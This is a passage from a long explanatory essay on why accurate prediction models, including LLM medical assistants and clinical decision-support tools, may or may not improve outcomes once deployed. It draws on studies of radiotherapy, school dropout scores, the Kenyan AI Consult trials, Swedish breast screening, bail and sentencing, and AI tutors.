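In that example, an auditor who followed the jobseekers would at least see that more of them were out of work. An auditor who checks only the model's accuracy may see it improve while people come to harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hospital that treats dying cancer patients with radiotherapy. Because the treatment has side-effects, the hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model to predict who will survive another six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects.

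The model bases its predictions on how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But they were the only patients radiotherapy was helping, because it works better on fast-growing tumours than on slow ones.

To illustrate the effect on the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Without treatment, 70 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 30 of those with fast-growing ones would survive.

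| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 0.70 |

The formula gives the same fall in survival. Half the patients lose a treatment that raised their survival by 20 points, so the average effect is 0.5 × (−1) × 20 = −10 points.

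The model gives only two scores, so many pairs of one survivor and one patient who died are tied, and the AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. Before the change, there are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 3,500 correctly and ties on 4,600, so the AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or 0.60. After the change, there are 10,000 pairs, with 4,900 ranked correctly and 4,200 tied, so the AUC is 0.70. The 20 extra deaths are all among patients the model had ranked lower, so each one makes its ranking look better.

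The hospital could instead have treated only the fast-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60% and the AUC at 0.60, and 100 patients would have avoided the side-effects. Someone who compared the two policies by AUC would choose the one under which more patients die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this isn't a freak case. Their theorem covers a simple setting, in which the treatment, the outcome and the patient's recorded characteristic each take only two values. It assumes that

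- doctors previously treated everyone or no one,
- they now treat one group and not the other, according to whether the model's prediction is above a cut-off, and
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Under these conditions, a substantial set of models will harm patients and still have an AUC at least as high as before. Harm depends on whether doctors take the treatment away from a group it helped or give it to a group it hurts, not on the model's accuracy on past cases. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment's effect didn't differ greatly between groups.

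A useful model can also appear to fail. Suppose that two equal groups of untreated patients have heart attack risks of 30% and 10%, and that doctors start treating the first group because a model ranks it higher. If the treatment halves that group's risk, the overall rate of heart attacks falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew models whenever their AUC dropped would withdraw this one even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

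Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight combinations of the old policy, the type of outcome and the direction in which the AUC moves. A rise in AUC accompanies harm in two of them and benefit in two, and the same is true of a fall. An auditor therefore can't tell from a rise in AUC alone whether patients benefited. In this simple setting, the auditor can work it out by also knowing what doctors did before and whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome. The theorem doesn't yet cover the usual case, in which doctors treat some patients and not others.

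If a model is well calibrated on past data and still well calibrated once doctors use it, then either doctors haven't changed anyone's treatment or they have changed it only where the change doesn't affect the outcome. Such a model is useless for deciding treatment, though it may still be useful for telling a family what to expect. In the radiotherapy example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but 30% of them survived.

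A calibration check would have flagged the model at this hospital, but it would also have flagged the heart attack model, where the predicted 30% became 15%. An auditor can easily tell the two apart by the direction of the error. If a model was calibrated on past patients, the gap between its predictions for a group and that group's outcomes is the effect of using it, provided nothing else has changed. That is a big assumption in a hospital, and van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model.

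### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Theorems and hypothetical hospital examples can show that more accurate predictions may not lead to better outcomes, but not how often this happens. The most detailed field evidence comes from schools. By 2015, more than half of American public schools had some kind of early-warning system to identify pupils likely to drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data from one such system, which Wisconsin launched in 2012.

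The system uses more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and the size of the school, to estimate the chance of graduating on time. It labels each pupil low, moderate or high risk, and about 11% are labelled high risk. The state recommends, but doesn't require, that schools attend to these pupils first, and each school decides what help to offer. About two-thirds of school districts regularly log on to see the scores.

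The predictions were good. Among roughly 215,000 pupils whose scores the researchers could compare with later outcomes, nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, against 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80. The scores understated most pupils' chances of graduating on time, but they ranked pupils in roughly the right order, which is what a school needs if it uses the ranking to decide whom to help first.

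Even so, the order was unfair to non-white pupils, although their scores were closer to the truth than white pupils' scores. Where 80% of a group went on to graduate, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

To find out whether the label helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Pupils just above the high-risk cut-off are much like those just below it, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. The comparison between moderate and high risk used 1,888 pupils. Those labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. Pupils labelled moderate-risk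 were 2.2 points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled low-risk, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

These figures are compatible with the system being anywhere from useless to very good. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so about 7,150 get the high-risk label. If the label helped all of them as much as it helped those near the cut-off, a gain of 4.8 points would mean about 340 more graduates a year, with an interval from about 140 fewer to 830 more. The extrapolation is also uncertain, because a pupil with a 30% chance of graduating may need different help from one with a 75% chance.

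The Wisconsin study shows that a state can run an accurate system for nearly a decade without knowing whether it works, but it doesn't prove that accurate prediction doesn't help. Randomised trials of similar systems are only slightly more informative. A trial in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 pupils found a small fall in chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades. Another, in 41 schools over two years, reached similar conclusions.

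The researchers then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the state's data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils left out of the training data. Of the 11% whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the other model ranked as most at risk.

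Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters because extra help adds the same amount, say, 5 points, to a pupil's chance of graduating whether that chance was 61% or 68%. Either list therefore produces the same number of extra graduates. In the formula, the two models change p₁ for different people, but e is the same for all of them.

That last step is an assumption. The researchers found no differences in the label's effect between groups of pupils, but their confidence intervals were so wide that they could easily have missed one. If help works only on pupils who would otherwise drop out, the individual model is better, because 39% of the pupils it picks would drop out, compared with 32% for the school-level model. With 7,150 places, it would reach about 500 more such pupils. The school-level model also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. But it is cheap and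 easy to explain, and it identifies the schools where dropouts are concentrated. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce a tenth of its dropouts, and a state can fund smaller classes in those schools without scoring individual pupils.

### Better predictions or more places

A state with money to improve its dropout programme could buy a better predictive model or hire more counsellors. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) works out which does more good in a simplified model of such programmes.

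Each person would gain a certain amount from the help, and the programme can afford to help a share α of the population. The planner predicts everyone's gain and helps those with the highest predictions. Let μ be the average gain, σ the spread of gains (their standard deviation) and γ the correlation between predicted and actual gains. If gains follow a bell curve, the programme's total benefit per head of population is

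αμ + γσφ(z),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and z is the point that leaves a share α of the curve above it. The first term is what the programme would achieve by picking people at random. The second is what prediction adds.

Suppose a school district has 10,000 pupils and can tutor 200 of them. Tutoring would raise pupils' test scores by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The district's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with pupils' actual gains.

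| | Pupils tutored | Total gain in test points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 200 | 1,000 |
| Current model (correlation 0.3) | 200 | 1,730 |
| Better model (correlation 0.4) | 200 | 1,970 |
| Current model, more tutors | 300 | 2,520 |
| Perfect prediction | 200 | 3,420 |

Prediction helps, since even the current model achieves over 70% more than choosing pupils at random. Improving it from 0.3 to 0.4 would be a big step for a model of this kind, but it would add only about 240 points, while tutoring another 100 pupils would add nearly 800. The better model would add about as much as 30 extra tutoring places, so the district should buy it only if it costs less than those places.

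Perdomo's prediction-access ratio divides the gain from slightly expanding the programme by the gain from an equally small improvement in prediction. In the simplest case it is roughly γ/α, and it is higher when the average person benefits a lot. The ratio grows as places become scarcer, because a better model improves only the choice of the few people who get help, while an extra place helps someone who would otherwise have received none.

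As Perdomo notes, this argument against spending money on accuracy applies only to help that benefits most people, such as tutoring, vaccines or cash. It doesn't apply to something like an invasive medical test, where a good model is also valuable for sparing people who would be harmed. The argument also requires the planner to know what each option costs. The set-up favors prediction in one way, because it assumes the planner can predict how much each person would gain, while most real systems predict only risk.

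Many agencies care more about finding the people in most trouble than about the total gain. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) therefore measures success by the share of the worst-off whom the agency sees. The paper calls prediction a "first and last-mile effort", because it helps a great deal to go from no model to a basic one, or to perfect an already excellent model when the agency has just enough capacity to see everyone in need. Between those extremes, where most real programmes are, expanding capacity usually finds more people than improving the model. The paper proves this for small, equal improvements when the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can't see more people than the target group contains.

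They then tested the idea on records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. An office that used the model to choose a tenth of jobseekers to see would find 28% of these long-term cases, and one that could see a quarter would find 56%. To find three-quarters of them, it would have to see about 40% of all jobseekers. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper performed 1% to 8% worse than the full model. An office that used the tree could make up the difference by seeing a few more people.

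The measure includes no penalty for interviewing someone who didn't need it, and it counts whether the office finds the people who do, not whether the interviews help them. If the interviews have no effect, neither a better model nor a bigger office will help anyone get a job.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, a follow-up by Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), simulates a cash transfer programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households, about a third of them below the poverty line. It costs about $13 to survey a household so that a model can estimate its poverty, and a transfer is worth $100. The simulation starts from a programme that has survey data on 20% of households and pays 5% of them.

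When the researchers measured success by the number of poor households that received money, a small increase in the number of transfers did far more good than an equal increase in the number of surveys. But a transfer cost about eight times as much as a survey, and once the researchers allowed for that, the programme's existing balance between the two was about right. They then used a standard economic measure that gives more weight to poorer families, set so that an extra dollar counts eight times as much for a household with half the consumption. Under this measure, with the same households and costs, the programme did better when it spent much of its initial budget on surveys.

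In the same paper, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues returned to German jobseekers and found that most of the benefit of prediction came from information about people's past dealings with the employment agency. Adding more data contributed little. They conclude that planners can't rely on a general theory to determine which investment matters most, and they provide software for working it out case by case. That seems right, so Perdomo's ratio is not a general reason to stop improving models.

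### When officials know what the action does

Better prediction does lead to better results for a large class of decisions, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named "prediction policy problems" in 2015. Perdomo describes these as policy questions that prediction can answer without direct research into causes. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is the simplest example, and deciding whether to replace a hip or knee is a more serious one. A patient who will die within the year gains little from a new hip, and the operation doesn't change which patients will die in that time, so the surgeon mainly needs a good forecast of survival.

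The formula shows why accuracy carries over here. Suppose that acting on someone who turns out to be a true case does an amount of good b, acting on anyone else does an amount of harm c, and acting doesn't change who is a true case. If r(X) is the risk for people with record X, the effect of acting on them is

e(X) = r(X) × b − (1 − r(X)) × c.

The effect now depends only on the risk, so the best rule is to act when r(X) is above c / (b + c). For example, the ovarian tumour model's usual cut-off of 10% is correct if a needed operation does nine times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. For someone who follows this rule, better information about risk can't make the results worse on average. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) gives a general version of this argument, in which prediction never has negative value for a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities and how much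 harm each mistake does.

The radiotherapy hospital didn't meet the conditions because the treatment changed the outcome that the model predicted, and the hospital hadn't asked which patients the treatment helped. Bail is a borderline case. A defendant in jail can't run away, so a judge needs only a forecast to estimate how much detention would reduce the risk of flight. But the judge can't tell from a risk score how three weeks in jail would affect the defendant's job or family.

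Even in a true prediction policy problem, choosing a model by its AUC alone can be a mistake, as *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) finds for outreach programmes with limited capacity. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI agents that build predictive models, compares two models with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.75. If a team received a million cases a month, 1% of them real, and could check only 5,000, the model with the higher AUC would find 562 real cases and the other would find 603. These figures are illustrative, because the researchers chose and scored both models on the same data.

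The best evidence that more accurate prediction can improve a public programme concerns eviction. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) simulated caseworkers going door to door to offer tenants help. Caseworkers using individual risk scores reached 8.5% more eviction-prone properties in the same time than those who went by neighbourhood, and 28% more than those who went to buildings with recent evictions. The improvement also closely tracked the model's AUC. This is nearly the opposite of the Wisconsin result, but it comes from a simulation that counted properties reached, not evictions prevented.

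It is not clear why individual scores matter more for tenants than for pupils. In a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues, summarised in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), choosing individuals beats choosing whole areas only when areas are fairly equal and the budget is large. This fits the result from Wisconsin, where schools are very unequal, but seems not to fit the eviction study's result from St. Louis, where neighbourhoods are highly segregated. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) offers two explanations. Caseworkers have to travel, so the cost of each visit depends on how the people at risk are spread across the city. Also, neighbourhoods that look very unequal may not be unequal enough to meet the model's definition. Both explanations are plausible, but they were found after the fact, and a planner elsewhere couldn't be confident which result to expect.

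Officials also have to know which action to take. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2024), Liu, Barocas and colleagues consider a college that wants fewer students to leave after their first year. Some students leave because they lack the necessary mathematics and need tutoring, and others because they work too many hours and need money. Mid-term grades may predict very well who will leave, but they don't show which help a student needs.

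Suppose a college has 1,600 students. A quarter lack the mathematics they need, a quarter lack the time, and the two problems are unrelated. Then 900 students have neither problem, 300 lack only mathematics, 300 lack only time and 100 lack both. Anyone with either problem will leave. A perfect forecast would therefore identify 700 students. Tutoring all of them would keep the 300 who lack only mathematics and waste the other 400 places. A mathematics test predicts who will leave less accurately, classifying 81% of students correctly, because it misses the 300 who lack only time. But it would flag only 400 students, and tutoring them would keep the same 300 at little more than half the cost.

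Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, predicting the outcome is the best use of a limited measurement budget only where a single action decides the outcome. An auditor can check whether that is the case before launch, without any data, by asking what staff will do with a high score and whether everyone with that score needs the same thing.

### Trials of accuracy itself

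Most trials compare a model with no model, so they can't show whether a more accurate model would have done more good. To find out, researchers need to test at least two models of different accuracy. In Wisconsin, they could randomly assign schools to four groups. One would get no list, one a list based on school-level data, and one a list based on individual scores. The fourth would get the school-level list and the money the individual scores would have cost, to spend on counsellors. If the group with the individual list produced clearly more graduates than either group with the school-level list, Wisconsin would have good reason to pay for accuracy.

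Such trials are difficult because they must be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise in graduation from about 65%, a trial needs roughly 1,400 high-risk pupils in each group. To detect a 1-point difference between two lists, it needs about 34,000 in each group, or nearly ten years' worth of Wisconsin's high-risk pupils in total. Assigning whole schools instead of individual pupils would require even more pupils. Developers also update their models far more often than anyone could repeat such a trial.

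Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose using data from a trial of earlier models to calculate the best and worst results a new, untried model could have. Their main assumption is that a correct prediction never leaves a patient worse off than a wrong one. They also assume that doctors put more trust in a model with a good record on a particular kind of patient, which helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong.

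The trial data can disprove the assumption that better prediction leads to better outcomes. Researchers take the patients for whom two models in the trial disagreed and the first was right, then compare those assigned to each model. If patients did better under the model that was wrong about them, the assumption is false. Passing this check doesn't prove the assumption, which could still fail for a future model.

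The method works best for diagnosis, where doctors can later establish the correct answer and the prediction doesn't alter it. It would suit a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, but not the radiotherapy model, because that model's predictions changed who survived. So far Zhang and colleagues have tried the method only in a partly simulated study. Hospitals that have already run trials with two or more diagnostic models could apply it to their existing records without enrolling more patients.

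## What happens when people use the system

A pre-deployment test usually scores the model alone, on complete, clearly written cases. Once the system is in use, someone has to describe the case to the model, understand the reply and decide whether to act on it.

Suppose a nurse makes the right decision in 70% of cases and a model does so in 90%. In 25% of cases the model is right and the nurse alone would be wrong. In 5% the model is wrong and the nurse alone would be right. Call these shares a and b. If the nurse adopts the model's answer in a fraction f of the cases where it would correct a mistake, and in a fraction g of those where it would cause one, the nurse's accuracy changes by

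a × f − b × g.

A nurse who takes the advice 30% of the time in both situations gains 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 points and reaches 76%. If the developer raises the model's accuracy to 95%, so that a is 28% and b is 3%, the nurse reaches only 77.5%. Taking the old model's advice twice as often would bring the nurse to 82%. Testing the model alone doesn't measure f, which is low when people neglect good advice, or g, which is high when they rely on bad advice.

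### Chatbots and the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind.

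The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
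| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used them did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using the models succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

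Part of the loss came from users leaving out important information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete message. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. As a result, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations.

An even larger loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions little better than someone picking at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

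Testing a system with real people is slow, so developers may prefer to have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real users, and their choices were much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

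The simulations also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated users' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real users' scores, and their scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related. This is likely because a language model playing a patient passes on the symptoms it has been given and understands the reply, while real users had trouble with both. Medical licensing exam questions did not predict users' performance any better. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%.

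All three models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A model that asked better questions could recover some of the missing symptoms. But more medical knowledge could add only about five points to the models' own score of 94.9%, and the score fell by 60 points when people used them. The participants were also acting out an illness. Someone who is really ill has no written scenario to copy from, but has more reason to be careful.

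Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before launch. An auditor can do this with invented cases, which makes it possible to measure potential harm without putting patients at risk.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, gives AI advice to professionals instead of patients. Clinical officers, who have a three-year qualification, see most of its patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. They must acknowledge a red alert but may ignore the advice. An earlier version required clinicians to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

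*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool, AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had diagnostic errors, compared with about 35% without it, and that about 49% had treatment errors, compared with about 57%.

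At first, clinicians mostly ignored the tool's advice. Penda also ran the tool silently for the control group, so it knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. Seeing the alerts initially made little difference, with 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ending with a red alert unresolved.

Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its test scores could not have predicted this change. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because engineers also fixed long delays in the alerts during the first month.

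The error figures call for some caution because the doctors rated written records, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes. A clinician who gave the same care but recorded more of it could have looked better. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and selected the doctors, and several of its employees were co-authors.

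Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour could also mislead an auditor. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

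### From better notes to patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial designed to measure patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, so all of an officer's patients fell into the same group.

The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the reported failures. The trial measured the tool at three levels.

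| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| The tool's advice | The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red-alert outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate |
| The clinician's records | With AI Consult, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high |
| The patient's health | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) |

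An auditor who stopped at either of the first two levels would have reported a clear success. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of red alerts, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The panel thought their choice whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues also found no clear change in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether people with high blood pressure started treatment, although some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

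The two figures for treatment failure seem to contradict each other, because more patients failed treatment in the AI group, yet an odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. The odds ratio is adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the control group's, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. The trial report doesn't explain the reversal, but an uneven spread can produce one, as in this invented example with two clinics.

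| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 60 failures in 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 18 failures in 2,000 (0.9%) | 42 failures in 3,500 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 108 failures in 5,000 (2.2%) | 102 failures in 5,000 (2.0%) |

The AI group's failure rate is a quarter lower in each clinic but higher overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. If something like this happened in Kenya, the adjusted figure is more reliable, though it still depends on whether the statistical model captured the differences properly.

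When failures are this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so the interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with AI Consult cutting failures by 45% or raising them by 8%. Agweyu and colleagues put the range at 13 fewer to one more failure per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, but an effect that large now looks unlikely. A smaller benefit or no benefit is still possible. A trial of deaths and hospital stays would need more than 100,000 patients.

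The trial may also have understated the benefit. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the control group had probably already used AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found signs that clinicians learned from the tool. Among those who used it, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two kinds of breast screening, the results for screening performance and a later health outcome favored the same group. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

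*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, with about the same rate of false positives. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women, because some would never have made them ill. Detecting those is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to treatment that does only harm.

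The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that these cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from those rates.

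| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one or better. Before seeing the results, the researchers set the largest increase in interval cancers they would tolerate at 20%, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but it includes 1, so they could not conclude that AI-supported screening was better. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives the absolute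 difference as a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

Matching the old results may be enough for a health service, because radiologists did 44% fewer readings, which would free a lot of their time. Stronger claims go beyond the data. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, highlighted a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but that figure compares 75 cancers with 89, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13.

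MASAI also hasn't shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from any difference due to chance, most of the other 65 or so must be cancers that standard screening would have found at a later round or that would never have caused trouble. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the extra cancers as a sign of benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to do harm. If the next round of screening finds fewer cancers in the AI group, the panel's interpretation will look much stronger.

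The result may not carry over to other screening programmes either. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that MASAI tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a larger trial, now under way in England, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

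### Judges with risk scores

Judges may have aims that a risk score ignores, whereas radiologists and the makers of screening software both want to find cancer. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for some people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

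One reason was age. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. A developer would say those judges ignored good advice. A judge could reply that sentences should also reflect how much someone is to blame, which the score doesn't measure.

Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly after Kentucky's 2011 bail law, and that the rise faded as judges returned to their old habits. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk assessment in only some cases. Seeing the assessment didn't make the judge's cash bail decisions significantly more accurate. Replacing the judge's decisions with the algorithm's recommendations would have made them less accurate, so following the advice more often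 would not have helped.

### AI tutors in three settings

An AI tutor's accuracy is a particularly weak guide to how much its users learn. Three trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

Teachers in Sierra Leone led their classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reported that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained the most.

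*One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools who had Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor attached. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small, much like those from the exercises alone. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

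The tutors, subjects and ages all differed, so these trials can't isolate the cause of their different results. In Tennessee, students seem to have neglected the tutor. The university students may have relied on the tutor to do work they needed to practise, but the grades alone can't show that. In Sierra Leone, a teacher decided when pupils used the tutor, which may have prevented both problems.

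### Where accuracy carried over

The results of Sweden's successful trial and Kenya's disappointing one are more similar than they seem. The estimated ratio was 0.88 for interval cancers in Sweden and 0.77 for treatment failures in Kenya, and both confidence intervals include 1. AI Consult would also have passed a non-inferiority test with a 20% margin, since the upper end of its interval is 1.08. But the Kenyan trial had not set such a margin in advance, and Penda introduced the tool to improve care, so matching the old results was not enough. Equal results could count as a success in MASAI because the AI also saved radiologists' time.

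Even so, an accurate AI system could help patients more easily in Sweden than in the other two studies. The system read the mammogram itself instead of relying on someone's description, and its score automatically determined how many radiologists looked at the image. Women whom the radiologists recalled had further tests, which could correct a false alarm before treatment began. Doctors already had effective treatments for the cancers they found. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants had to supply the symptoms and choose among the suggestions by themselves. In Nairobi, clinicians could leave an alert unresolved, and about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so it had little room to improve their health.

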